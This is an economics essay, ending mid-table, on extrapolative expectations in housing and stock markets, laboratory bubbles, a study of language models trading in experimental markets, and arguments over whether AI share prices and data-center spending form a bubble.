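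For years two to five, respondents again revised their forecasts in the direction of the news, though by less. In the price records, growth over a single year barely predicted growth in those later years. Each extra point of annual growth over five years was followed by 0.38 points a year less growth in years two to five, so if prices had grown 5 points a year faster than normal, they would later grow 1.9 points a year slower than normal on average. Ma (2017), in *Momentum and Reversion to Fundamentals*, likewise found that households' expectations reflect the momentum in house prices but not the eventual return towards fundamentals.

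The same forecasting habit can make a buyer underreact over one year and overreact over five. Suppose a buyer adds a fifth of the latest gain to next year's forecast and a slightly smaller fraction to the forecast for each year after that. This is too little for the first year, when about half of the gain carries over, and too much for later years, when none of it does or the trend reverses. A test at one horizon therefore cannot show whether people overreact in general. AI forecasters could likewise underestimate next year's models and overestimate those of the next decade.

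Some respondents may not have trusted Zillow's figures. Distrust would shrink every revision, which might explain part of the underreaction at one year, but it would not lead anyone to raise a forecast they should have lowered. The benchmark is a more serious worry, because the reversal was statistically clear in only slightly more than half of the zip codes and forty years of prices contain few complete housing cycles. A household that had never seen those records could hardly have known the figure of −0.38.

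The new beliefs lasted and affected decisions. When Armona and colleagues questioned respondents again two months later, the effect on one-year forecasts was almost unchanged. Respondents also divided $1,000 between a savings account paying 2 percent and a fund that followed local house prices, knowing that two of them would receive the proceeds. Those who became more optimistic moved money towards the housing fund. *Betting on the House*, a field experiment, found a similar response when the stakes were larger. In it, 57,910 US homeowners who had listed their homes for sale were sent letters about price trends, and those whom the letters made more optimistic were less likely to sell.

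### Local experience and national forecasts

Kuchler and Zafar (2019), in *Personal Experiences and Expectations about Aggregate Outcomes*, found that people extrapolate from local house prices to national ones. Americans who had recently seen prices rise in their own area expected larger increases in US prices, and those whose local prices had been more volatile gave a wider range of possible national outcomes. Local prices are relevant evidence for predicting local prices, but relying on them is harder to defend when predicting national prices, because everyone is forecasting the same thing and better evidence is available. Similarly, people who lost their jobs became more pessimistic about national unemployment.

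A Bank of Canada study, *Personal Experiences and House Price Expectations*, found that Canadians also project local price changes onto the national market. Guren (2022), in a comment on Shiller and Thompson's update, cites research using Facebook data that found people's expectations also depended partly on how much prices had risen where their out-of-town friends lived.

Like the investors in stock-market surveys, these people may be learning from experience, which can look like overreaction even when they learn carefully. In *Understanding Rationality and Disagreement in House Price Expectations*, Li, Van Nieuwerburgh and Wang (2025) modeled forecasters who are unsure of the long-run growth rate of house prices and learn it slowly. These forecasters revise their forecasts too far because each surprise also changes their estimate of the long-run rate. The model matched actual forecasts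 better once Li and colleagues added behavioral biases, so slow learning seems to be only part of the explanation.

### How a small mistake can produce a boom and a bust

In *An Extrapolative Model of House Price Dynamics* (Glaeser and Nathanson, 2015), home buyers make one modest mistake, which is to treat each past sale price as a measure of demand at the time. To decide what a house is worth, buyers need to know how strong demand for the area is and how it will develop, and past prices are a natural guide. But those prices also included whatever earlier buyers were willing to pay for growth they expected, which the buyers in the model overlook.

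In a toy example much simpler than the model, homes in a town sell for $400,000. A new employer arrives and permanently raises demand to a level that supports a price of $440,000. Each year's buyers pay the price that current demand supports plus half of the previous year's price change, because they take that change as a sign of where demand is going.

| Year | Price that demand supports | Last year's price change | Price paid |
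|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| 1 | $440,000 | $0 | $440,000 |
| 2 | $440,000 | +$40,000 | $460,000 |
| 3 | $440,000 | +$20,000 | $450,000 |
| 4 | $440,000 | −$10,000 | $435,000 |
| 5 | $440,000 | −$15,000 | $432,500 |
| 6 | $440,000 | −$2,500 | $438,750 |

In year 2, buyers see that prices have jumped and pay extra because they expect growth that never comes. Buyers in year 3 see a further rise of $20,000 and read it as stronger demand, although it came entirely from the year 2 buyers' optimism. Because this rise was smaller than the one before, they add a smaller premium, and the price falls. The next buyers take the fall as a sign of weakening demand and pay less than the house is worth. Demand changed only once, but prices kept rising afterward, overshot and then fell too low.

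In Glaeser and Nathanson's full model, house prices show momentum over one year, reverse over five, and swing more in the long run than fundamentals justify. Buyers in the model also fail to foresee busts and are overconfident about their valuations. Armona and colleagues note that the revisions in their experiment are close in size to those the model assumes. The mistake is easy to make, since professional economists also use trends in house prices to infer trends in demand, as Glaeser and Nathanson point out in the version published in 2017.

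If the model is right, buyers' beliefs help create the price momentum they are trying to forecast. The momentum is then real and helps predict next year's prices, but it is not evidence that fundamentals are still improving.

### Areas that boomed, crashed and recovered

*The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight* (Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade, 2022) treats the period as one long cycle of boom, bust and rebound, in which buyers became too optimistic about an improvement that was real. The rebound complicates the view from 2012, when the boom looked like a plain case of buyers getting carried away. In Orange County, prices (not adjusted for inflation) passed their 2006 level again in 2018.

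The areas with the largest house-price booms from 1997 to 2006 tended to have the largest busts from 2006 to 2012 and the largest rebounds from 2012 to 2019. In his comment, Guren reports that the size of an area's boom accounts for 62 percent of the variation across areas in total price growth between 1997 and 2017. Some of this link is automatic, because the total includes the boom. But if over-optimism alone had caused the booms, the busts should have erased them, and the places that boomed most would have had no particular reason to end up with more total growth.

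To separate real improvement from over-optimism, Chodorow-Reich and colleagues first estimate how much each city's prices should have grown in the long run, based on local incomes, amenities, urbanization and how easily builders can add homes. They use instruments, which are variables that help predict these conditions but that the housing boom should not have caused. Prices and rents both grew faster from 1997 to 2019 in cities with better fundamentals on this measure. Rent growth matters because tenants don't pay more in the hope of reselling at a profit. The same cities had larger booms, busts and rebounds.

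A model then accounts for the path prices took. In the late 1990s, the benefits of living in some cities begin to grow faster. Households notice but overestimate how fast, because they have what economists call diagnostic expectations, which give too much weight to outcomes that recent evidence has made more likely. Guren gives the example that people overestimate how many Irish people have red hair because red hair is more common in Ireland than elsewhere. Similarly, a few good years make very fast growth more likely than it was, and households overestimate how likely it has become. Prices fall when further evidence corrects their beliefs, and foreclosures push prices below what fundamentals support. Once the foreclosures clear, prices recover to a path that is higher than the old one but lower than buyers expected at the peak.

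In this account, the price growth that lasted measures how much fundamentals improved. Over-optimism pushed prices above the level those fundamentals supported, and foreclosures then pushed them far below it. Surveys of home buyers helped Chodorow-Reich and colleagues choose between theories of belief. Buyers' ten-year expectations started too high and came down gradually during the crash, whereas people who simply extrapolated price changes should have become gloomy about the next decade. Diagnostic expectations predict the gradual decline, and according to Guren, most rival theories do not.

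The rebound could have other causes. The Federal Reserve kept short-term interest rates near zero from 2009 to 2016, and prices in 2019 might also have been too high. The surveys give some evidence against a second wave of over-optimism, since buyers' ten-year forecasts stayed around 4 to 5 percent a year from 2012 to 2020. But nobody in 2006 could have used price and rent data up to 2019 to work out how much of the boom would last.

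Chodorow-Reich and colleagues do not treat the recovery as a full vindication of the boom, because their model would have no bust without over-optimism. Even a buyer who was right about Orange County's long-run prospects in 2006 had to wait about 12 years for prices to recover, and many owners with large mortgages could not wait. Some readers have nevertheless taken the recovery as a full vindication. The Marginal Revolution post *In other words, it wasn't much of a real estate bubble* (2021) presented an earlier version of the paper that way, and quoted a passage about a rival study by Howard and Liebersohn, in which differences in regional income growth explain the whole cycle.

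### Long-run expectations as a warning sign

Shiller and Thompson suggest looking for signs of a housing bubble in buyers' ten-year expectations, because one-year forecasts were too low even at the height of the boom. They applied this test to the pandemic, when prices in the four counties rose 14 to 18 percent in the year to mid-2021. Buyers surveyed in 2020 had expected only 3.4 percent. In 2021, buyers expected prices to rise 6.3 percent over the next year but just 4.1 percent a year over the next ten. Shiller and Thompson therefore declined to call the surge a bubble "in the classic sense", although they saw fear of missing out in the bidding wars.

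Guren agreed with their verdict but would not rely on expectations alone. He also cited the absence of rapid credit growth and of widespread home buying for quick resale. The survey's warning sign is based on a single episode, since no other survey of its kind covers the whole boom and bust of the 2000s.

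## How extrapolation can inflate prices, and the argument applied to AI

Investors' expectations can cause a bubble only if they move prices, and a small change in those expectations can greatly change the price of a long-lived asset. In the earlier example of a share whose payouts grow steadily forever, buyers who required an 8 percent return would pay 20 times next year's payout if they expected growth of 3 percent, 33.3 times if they expected 5 percent, and 100 times if they expected 7 percent.

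Much of the increase depends on buyers expecting the faster growth to last forever. Buyers who expect payouts to grow by 5 percent a year for ten years and by 3 percent after that will pay only about 23.3 times next year's payout. Overestimating how long fast growth will last, as home buyers did in 2004, therefore raises the price far more than overestimating next year's growth.

Estimates of value can therefore differ widely. *Financial bubbles* (2014) argues that bubbles form easily when investors have no firm estimate of value to anchor the price.

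### How rising prices feed on themselves

Overpricing can persist even when some investors understand exactly what is happening. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *X-CAPM*, modeled a stock market with two kinds of investor. Rational traders forecast prices correctly on average and know how everyone else thinks. Extrapolators form their beliefs from past price changes:

expected price change = λ₀ + λ₁ × sentiment

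Sentiment is a weighted average of past price changes, as described earlier. In the main version, λ₀ is 0 and λ₁ is 1, so extrapolators expect prices to change by that average. The weights are based on Gallup's surveys of investors, and the price change over the year that began four years ago counts 22 percent as much as the change over the latest year.

Suppose companies announce unexpectedly good dividends. Share prices rise, as they should. Extrapolators see the rise, expect more of the same and buy, which pushes prices up again and makes them more optimistic still. With enough rational traders in the market, this feedback settles at a finite price:

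price = constant + (dividend ÷ interest rate) + B × sentiment

B is positive, so after a run of gains, prices are higher than dividends alone would justify. When half of the investors are extrapolators, yearly price changes have a standard deviation 30 percent higher than when all investors are rational. If everyone extrapolates, the feedback may never settle, in which case the model has no equilibrium price. Making 5 percent of investors rational restored an equilibrium in every case the researchers tried.

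Rational traders reduce their holdings only a little when prices are too high, so the overpricing persists. They know that extrapolators will remember the recent gains for some time and keep buying, so returns in the near future will not be especially low, and selling heavily would mean giving up those returns. Extrapolators also do not run out of money quickly. In simulations where they begin with half of all wealth, they still have 40 percent of it after 50 years.

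The overpricing fades as the gains get older and extrapolators give them less weight. Extrapolators expect their sentiment, on average, to stay at its current level, but it drifts back to normal, so poor returns tend to follow high prices.

### From good news to a crash

The 2014 model does not produce the sustained run-ups or heavy trading seen in historical bubbles. Barberis and colleagues adapted it in a 2018 paper to explain both. The asset in the new model makes a single payment after 50 quarters, and news about its size arrives before then. Fundamental traders, who make up 30 percent of investors, compare the price with fundamental value and expect any gap to close by the next quarter. The other 70 percent are extrapolators, who give 90 percent of the weight to a "growth signal" based on past price changes and 10 percent to whether the asset looks overpriced. No one can sell short (sell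 borrowed shares to profit from a fall), so skeptics can only sell the shares they own.

The growth signal follows a simple rule:

next signal = 0.9 × current signal + 0.1 × latest price change

The growth signal's effect on the price depends on who is still in the market. When everyone is in the market, the weight on growth is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. The weight on value is 0.3 from fundamental traders plus 0.07 from extrapolators, or 0.37. Each extra point of growth signal adds 0.63 ÷ 0.37, or 1.7 points, to the price. Once the fundamental traders have sold out, only the extrapolators' 0.07 weight on value holds the price down, and each extra point of growth signal adds 9 points.

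In the paper's main example, four quarters of good news follow ten quarters with no news. The table shows five quarters from that example, calculated from the model's equations. The calculation leaves out the small random shifts in extrapolators' weights, which barely affect the price here. With no news, fundamental value rises by 0.9 a quarter because the risk remaining before the final payment shrinks.

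| Quarter | News about final payment | Growth signal | Fundamental value | Price | Overpricing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +2 | 0.90 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 0.0 |
| 12 | +4 | 1.10 | 71.8 | 72.1 | 0.3 |
| 13 | +6 | 1.51 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 1.7 |
| 14 | +6 | 2.19 | 85.6 | 93.3 | 7.7 |
| 15 | 0 | 3.26 | 86.5 | 103.9 | 17.4 |

In quarter 12, extrapolators start reacting to the first rise, but fundamental traders sell to them and keep the overpricing small. By quarter 13, the fundamental traders have nothing left to sell. The good news stops in quarter 15, but the price rises another 10.6 points because extrapolators are responding to the previous quarter's 12.9-point rise.

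The boom ends without any bad news. The growth signal holds steady only if the price rises each quarter by as much as the signal. In quarter 17 the signal is 4.3 but the price rises by only 4.0, so enthusiasm starts to fall. The price peaks at 116.1 in quarter 18 and then falls, and each fall weakens the signal further. Fundamental traders return in quarter 23, when the price is 93.4 and fundamental value is 93.7.

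The good news in this example was true, and it permanently added 18 points to the expected payment. A bubble can therefore form around a real improvement and keep growing after the improvement has stopped. Large bubbles are rare in the model. Overpricing of more than 10 points occurs about once every 17 years, because it requires several pieces of very good news in quick succession. The biggest bubbles follow news that gets better and better and then tapers off.

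The model also explains why trading is so heavy near the top of a bubble. Recent gains give extrapolators a strong reason to buy, while the high price gives them a strong reason to sell, so a slight shift in how they weigh the two leads to a large trade. Barberis and colleagues found the predicted link between trading and past returns in four historical episodes. For internet shares, the correlation between turnover and the past year's return was 0.73 from 1998 to 2002, but −0.14 over the next two years. For US house sales, it was 0.96 from 2003 to 2008 and 0.2 afterward.

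The researchers chose these episodes knowing how they had ended, and say their paper does not settle whether such episodes were irrational. They also chose how many investors in their model extrapolate. Their memory weight of 0.9 a quarter is much higher than the average of 0.56 that Greenwood and Shleifer estimated from surveys. A lower weight makes the model's bubbles larger but shorter.

### Laboratory markets with a known fair value

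Anyone who calls a real share overpriced has to defend an estimate of its value. Experimenters can avoid this by creating an asset and setting the odds of its dividends. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988) ran markets of 15 or 30 trading periods. At the end of each period, every share paid the same random dividend, and traders knew the odds. If the average dividend were 10 cents, for example, a share with 15 dividends left would be worth about $1.50, and one with five left about 50 cents.

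In 14 of 22 experiments, prices rose above this value and then crashed. Bubbles were less common among experienced traders but did not disappear. Williams and colleagues also found that the balance of orders helped predict prices:

change in average price = −(average dividend) + b × (bids − offers in the previous period)

When bids and offers were equal, the price fell by about one average dividend per period, just as fundamental value did. The coefficient b was positive, so excess bids tended to push the next price up. The researchers took excess bids as a sign that traders hoped to profit from rising prices. Later experimenters asked traders directly for their forecasts. Barberis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Haruvy and others that found extrapolation during these bubbles.

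According to *Institutionalization in Efficient Markets* (2016), bubbles have still formed in laboratory markets under many changes to the rules, including short selling, brokerage fees, dividends known with certainty and the presence of informed insiders. But in one set of experiments, prices did not run up or crash when traders could sell short but could not borrow to buy.

### Language models as traders

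Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, repeated this kind of experiment with 14 large language models. In most markets, 20 copies of the same model traded with one another. In others, two models supplied 12 traders each. Every trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and could not borrow or sell short.

After three practice periods, the models traded for 20 periods. Each period, cash earned 5 percent interest and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 units, with equal probability. The average dividend was 0.7, so a share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05, or 14 units. The experimenters bought back all shares at 14 at the end, which kept the value constant. The instructions stated this value. The models also forecast prices and earned a bonus for each forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price.

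The traders' forecasts rose after gains. The table shows how many percentage points each extra percentage point of past return added to the return they expected, controlling for differences between traders, rounds and simulations.

| Forecast horizon | Latest return | One period earlier | Two periods earlier | Three periods earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest period | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.182 | 0.103 |
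| Two periods | 0.347 | 0.413 | 0.297 | 0.159 |
| Five periods | 0.468 | 0.488 | 0.313 | 0.128 |
| Ten periods | 0.438 | 0.380 | 0.120 | −0.081 |

A 10 percent rise in the latest period thus added about 4.4 percentage points to the models' forecast return over the next ten periods. Ouyang and Sui read the larger coefficients at longer horizons as evidence that the models turned short trends into long ones. But these forecasts cover the total return over each horizon, so the coefficients should grow somewhat as the horizon lengthens. Spread over ten periods, the coefficient of 0.438 is about 0.04 per period.

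The models also differed greatly in how accurately they priced the asset. In markets with a single model, six of the 14 kept the typical gap between price and fair value below one unit. The typical gap was more than 10 units for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but the later Llama 3.3 priced the asset almost perfectly. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the results are a poor guide to how current ones would trade.

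Ouyang and Sui then changed the instructions. Some prompts encouraged a particular habit, and others discouraged it and directed attention to fundamentals. The reported results appear to be average prices:

| Habit targeted | Discouraged | No added prompt | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating instead of anchoring on value | 14.73 | 16.96 | 20.15 |
| Chasing momentum instead of following news | 15.44 | 16.96 | 22.28 |

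On this reading, discouraging extrapolation removed about three-quarters of the overpricing, and encouraging it doubled the overpricing. The increase was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though the effect of encouraging momentum trading was. The prompts that discouraged extrapolation also pointed models towards the asset's value, so the drop in price can't be attributed to reduced extrapolation alone.

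The models' written reasoning suggests another motive. When the price was above 14, it included more about buying an overpriced share in order to resell it. A trader can do this while knowing what the share is worth, so some of the overpricing may have come from deliberate speculation. The models' training data also contained a lot of writing about bubbles, possibly including accounts of this experiment, and the models may have been imitating it.

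Laboratory markets show that traders can push prices above a value they have all been told. They cannot show how often this happens when people risk their savings over many years, or whether it is happening in AI. Nobody can tell investors what an AI company will earn in 2035, and investors who disagree about that may all be reasoning well. Laboratory assets also involve no new technology, so traders never have to judge whether a run of good news marks a lasting change.

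### The argument applied to AI

The claim that extrapolation is inflating an AI bubble rests on four premises:

1. Investors, forecasters and executives expect more from AI after recent gains in capability, share prices or revenue.
2. They expect those gains to continue further than their persistence warrants.
3. They act on these beliefs by buying shares, lending money or building data centers.
4. Prices and spending overshoot as a result, because more cautious people do not fully offset them.

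People who think the boom reflects real prospects can accept that beliefs have followed recent gains and that people act on those beliefs. The main dispute is whether people overestimate how long recent gains will persist. The models do not help settle this, because they assume that extrapolators overreact. They do show that informed traders may leave much of the resulting overpricing in place.

Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, makes the argument most directly in *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), where he writes that "markets extrapolate today's conditions into the distant future". He points out that US shares sold for 7.5 times depressed earnings in the slump of December 1974 and for 35 times record earnings in March 2000. He thinks investors are now treating record profits, rapid AI progress and a strong economy as if they were permanent.

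This would make investors count the same good news twice. Suppose a company normally earns $1 a share and sells for 20 times earnings, or $20. In a boom it earns $1.50, and investors who expect faster growth pay 33.3 times that, or $50. If earnings and the multiple both return to normal, the price falls by 60 percent, although earnings fall by only a third.

The historical multiples do not prove that investors were extrapolating. Buyers in 1974 may have demanded a higher return because the future looked risky, which would also have lowered prices. Grantham also cites GMO's study of more than 300 cases in which an asset's inflation-adjusted price rose two standard deviations above its long-term trend. He reports that in the stock markets of large developed countries, prices had always fallen back to the old trend.

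GMO calls every such departure a bubble, whatever its cause. A lasting improvement in profits could also push prices that far above trend, and Grantham accepts that some cases in oil and developing markets were real shifts. He also concedes that US shares have not returned to trend since their peak in December 2021. They fell by 25 percent in 2022, but he thinks the arrival of ChatGPT ended the decline early.

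Grantham compares AI's importance to that of the railways and expects such inventions to attract too much money precisely because they are impressive. In January 2026 he wrote that the usual signs of a market top, such as a collapse in the most speculative shares, had not yet appeared. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he called the economy's dependence on AI spending "terra incognita" but did not give a final warning. Cabili (2026) reported in *Jeremy Grantham warns the AI boom has pushed stocks to a historic valuation peak* that by late June Grantham was describing the stock market listing of the rocket company SpaceX as a possible sign of a top. On a podcast covered by Herald Business, he said that the bubble would certainly burst within a few years, and possibly within days, a range so wide that it gives investors little help with timing.

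### Reasons for a bust that do not depend on extrapolation

Much of the bearish case would hold even if investors had judged AI's progress correctly. Edward Chancellor, a historian of financial speculation who wrote the second half of Grantham's essay, argues that the largest technology companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each fears that if it holds back, a rival will win the market, so together they build too much. They could overinvest even if each forecast total demand accurately.

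Competition could also pass AI's benefits on to customers. Chancellor writes that Britain's first railways earned monopoly-like profits, but by the end of the 1840s boom three separate lines ran between London and Peterborough. Railway shares lost more than 65 percent of their value in the second half of that decade, although the railways went on to transform the country. He suggests that AI could become a commodity, as broadband did.

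Cheap credit and circular deals are further worries. Chancellor notes that in 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, committed $100 billion to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI would spend money on Nvidia's products. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it would be if customers had to find the money elsewhere.

Accounting can also inflate reported profits during a building boom. When a cloud company buys $30 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, the seller records $30 billion of revenue immediately, but the buyer records a cost of only $5 billion a year. Total reported profits rise as long as spending keeps growing. This can encourage investors to project those profits forward, which treats a temporary effect of the spending as permanent.

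A growing supply of shares may also end a boom. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, GMO's letter for the third quarter of 2026, Inker and Pease ask whether large sales of new shares could bring prices down even if demand for AI holds up. New shares give enthusiastic investors more to buy, so the same enthusiasm supports a lower price.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, relies even less on extrapolation. In April, Storm (2026) argued in *Russell's Teapot* that the bubble had peaked and listed four warning signs: cash shortages at AI companies, a developing price war, trouble in private lending, and weak growth combined with inflation that was raising energy and borrowing costs. He attributes the spending mostly to fear of missing out, stirred up by executives' predictions of superintelligence. People who invest because of such predictions may be making a mistake,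 but they are not necessarily expecting past returns to continue.

Storm mainly argues that AI will raise productivity too little to pay for the investment, even without those four problems. He expects people to lose most of the time AI saves on some tasks to checking output, correcting errors and repairing unreliable software. As evidence, he cites a survey of 6,000 companies in which about 80 percent of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. If AI's long-run effect is this small, AI shares are overpriced, however investors formed their beliefs. But during those three years the models were weaker and companies were only beginning to use them. Storm's forecast also relies partly on extrapolation, since it assumes that the small effects reported so far will continue.

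## The case that AI prices and spending reflect real prospects

Share prices can soar and then crash even if investors use all the available evidence correctly. Economists who defend technology booms as rational argue that uncertainty about a new technology raises share prices, and that the technology's success can later bring them down. Others infer AI's prospects from what companies spend on it, or argue that optimism can help create the growth that investors expect.

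### Why uncertainty can make a share worth more

In the earlier example, a share that will pay $5 next year is worth $100 if buyers require an 8 percent return and know that payouts will grow by 3 percent a year. Now suppose that growth is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. The share would be worth about $71 in the first case and $167 in the second, for an average of $119. Expected growth is still 3 percent, but uncertainty has added $19 to the share's value, because faster growth adds more than slower growth takes away.

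Uncertainty about a company's growth can raise the value of its shares. The finance economists Pástor and Veronesi (2004) used this idea in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* to question whether technology shares were overpriced at the dot-com peak. In their example, a share sells for 50 times next year's dividend, and investors require a 20 percent return. If investors know the dividend growth rate, it has to be 18 percent to justify the price. If they are unsure of it, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of about 13 percent is enough. But much of the value then comes from the best outcomes, because the possible growth rates run up to almost 20 percent, where the formula gives an infinite price.

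Many technology companies pay no dividends, so Pástor and Veronesi built a model of price relative to book value, the accounting value of the shareholders' stake. When the Nasdaq index peaked on March 10, 2000, its companies traded at 8.55 times book value. The table shows the model's results, assuming investors expected these companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on book value than older companies for an average of 20 years. It also assumes investors required an extra return of 3 percentage points a year to hold the older companies' shares.

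| Uncertainty about long-run profitability (standard deviation, points a year) | Price ÷ book value | Yearly volatility of returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.87 | 24.5% |
| 3.00 | 7.41 | 40.4% |
| 3.38 | 8.55 | 46.7% |
| Actual Nasdaq | 8.55 | 41.5% in March 2000; 47.0% on average in 2000 |

Nobody can observe this uncertainty directly, and Pástor and Veronesi chose the figure of 3.38 to match the price. Volatility provides a check, because uncertain investors should revise their valuations sharply when news arrives. The level of uncertainty that matched the price also roughly reproduced the volatility. Among 2,691 Nasdaq companies, those whose prices implied more uncertainty tended to have more volatile shares, with a correlation of 0.53.

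Extrapolation could produce high volatility too, as it does in the model by Barberis and colleagues. The assumed profit advantage is also open to doubt. In late 1999, Nasdaq companies were earning about 10 percent on book value, compared with nearly 19 percent for older companies. Pástor and Veronesi defend the assumption partly with stock analysts' forecasts, which put long-term earnings growth at 28.8 percent a year for Nasdaq companies and 15.1 percent for the others. Shleifer found such forecasts too optimistic for fast-growing companies. Companies listed on Nasdaq in 1972 later earned only 1.35 percentage points a year more than the rest.

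The model also offers a rational explanation for the crash. Nasdaq companies' profitability fell from 9 percent in 1999 to −3 percent in 2000. Investors who were very unsure about the long run should have learned a lot from this, and in the model they cut the expected profit advantage from 3 percentage points to 0.9. That lowers the model's price-to-book ratio from 6.9 to 3.4, close to the 3.5 to which the actual ratio fell. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that irrationality isn't needed to explain the prices, not that investors were fully rational.

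### How success can bring prices down

Profits were terrible during the dot-com crash, but in the model from Pástor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), a crash can happen while the technology is succeeding. The model starts with an invention that might make the economy more or less productive. At first, a few companies try it on a small scale. If it fails, investors who also own many other companies lose little, so they demand little extra return for taking this risk.

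Good early results from a new technology raise expected profits, and with them share prices. But the same results also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology. A disappointment would then hurt nearly every company and household at once, and owning a wide range of shares would no longer protect investors. They therefore demand a higher return, especially on shares in the new technology, and this lowers the price of those shares.

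The $5 share can illustrate both stages. Good news raises expected growth from 3 to 5 percent, and the price rises from $100 to $167. Adoption then spreads, and buyers raise the return they require from 8 to 10 percent. The price falls 40 percent, back to $5 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $100, even though expected growth is still 5 percent.

In the model, switching to the technology is irreversible, so it is worthwhile only if the expected gain in productivity is large enough:

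expected gain ≥ (C ÷ A) + ½ × (γ − 1) × A × σ²

C reflects the cost of converting to the new technology, A is roughly the number of years over which the gain builds up, γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, and σ (sigma) is the remaining uncertainty. In the main simulations, conversion uses up a tenth of the economy's capital, γ is 4 and A is about 18. Eight years of small-scale trials reduce the uncertainty from 4 percentage points to about 3.5. The expected gain must then be at least 3.9 points a year, of which 0.6 covers the conversion cost and 3.3 compensates for risk.

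Risk also has a large effect on the share price. With these settings, the model's formulas imply that shares in the new technology are worth about 80 percent less if it just passes the threshold than if it just misses, although expected profits are almost the same. The economy adopts the technology anyway because people expect it to make them richer.

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, investors don't know that the new technology will be widely adopted, so they don't sell before prices fall. The chance of wide adoption is about 2 percent when the technology first appears. Across 50,000 simulated histories, investors on average earned the returns they had expected. The boom and bust appears only in the average of the histories in which the technology was widely adopted. Historians see the same pattern in railways and the internet partly because they study technologies that succeeded. Such an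 episode is not a bubble by Fama's definition, since nobody could have predicted the decline. The price also equals fundamental value throughout.

If this account is right, the beta of new-technology shares, which measures how much they tend to move when the rest of the market moves by 1 percent, should climb steeply as wide adoption approaches. Older companies' shares should also become more volatile. Nasdaq's beta rose from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002, and the volatility of older companies' shares rose from 8 percent in 1995 to 21 percent by the end of 2002. The beta of US railroad shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares lost 58 percent of their value and other shares lost 34 percent.

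Pástor and Veronesi argue that behavioral models would not predict this because such models usually leave out economy-wide risk. But Pástor and Veronesi partly infer the dates of adoption, 2002 for the internet and about 1857 for the railroads, from the same share prices they use to test their model. Each railroad estimate uses only 36 months of returns, and there was also a banking panic in 1857.

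Most of the survey evidence described earlier counts against the rational account, because investors became less hopeful after prices fell instead of expecting higher returns. Value Line's professional forecasts fit that account better.

The model also assumes that only a negligible amount of capital goes into the technology before adoption. Pástor and Veronesi concede that it cannot explain the unused optical fiber laid in the 1990s, and that irrationality may have contributed to both the overbuilding and the share prices. That assumption is a serious problem when applying the model to AI, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year before anyone knows how much the technology will raise productivity.

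### Central bank economists on AI shares

In *The AI boom*, an August 2026 blog post, European Central Bank economists Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI. They argue that US share prices will probably fall from current levels whether or not those levels are rational, though their views are not necessarily the bank's. On the behavioral view, prices fall when overconfidence fades. On the rational view, investors have paid for a small chance of enormous profits, and prices will fall as AI spreads because investors will demand more compensation for a risk they can no longer diversify away.

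The post allows that profits could grow fast enough to outweigh the higher return investors demand. Prices could also rise much further before any fall, and might still be above today's level after it. Andersson and colleagues think nobody can know the timing in advance. They worry about the damage a fall would do in Europe, where households hold around €440 billion in US technology shares, largely through funds, and policymakers have less room to cut interest rates than they had after the dot-com crash.

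The claim that prices will probably fall is stronger than the rational model supports. If investors could foresee a probable fall, they would sell now, and prices would already be lower. The model predicts a fall only if the whole economy adopts AI and investors do not yet fully expect it to. If they already consider wide adoption nearly certain, they have raised the return they require, and this mechanism gives no reason to expect a further fall. The post's historical precedents, which include railways, electricity, radio and the internet, are also all technologies that succeeded.

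### What companies must believe about AI

Capital spending offers another way to estimate AI's prospects, since managers who want to make money will invest only if they expect the investment to pay. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, ask what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would have to believe for their spending to make sense. The output of the AI sector in their model depends on its productivity and its capital:

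output = productivity^(2/3) × capital^(1/3)

Companies keep adding capital until another dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. In this model, the best amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so the amount companies build indicates how much they think productivity has risen.

The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter treat this as the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, which implies a capital stock of $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. If productivity has been multiplied by m, this money must replace the old equipment that wears out in the first year, expand the stock to m times its original size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

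620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) = 2,452

The solution is m ≈ 2.7, so if companies expect the last dollar they invest to just break even, they must believe that AI has made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. If they expect that dollar to do better than break even, they must believe in a larger gain.

More than half of the $2,452 billion is for replacing equipment, so m depends on how long chips last. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, m would be about 2.3. Three-quarters of the spending falls in 2026 and 2027, but no company had issued formal guidance for 2027 when Wachter and Wachter made their estimates. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, m would be about 2.4. The 2022 figure includes some warehouses and offices, and leaving them out would raise m.

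To project growth, Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. This gives three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Total productivity gain in AI sector | AI's share of output | GDP added by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 20% |
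| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58% |

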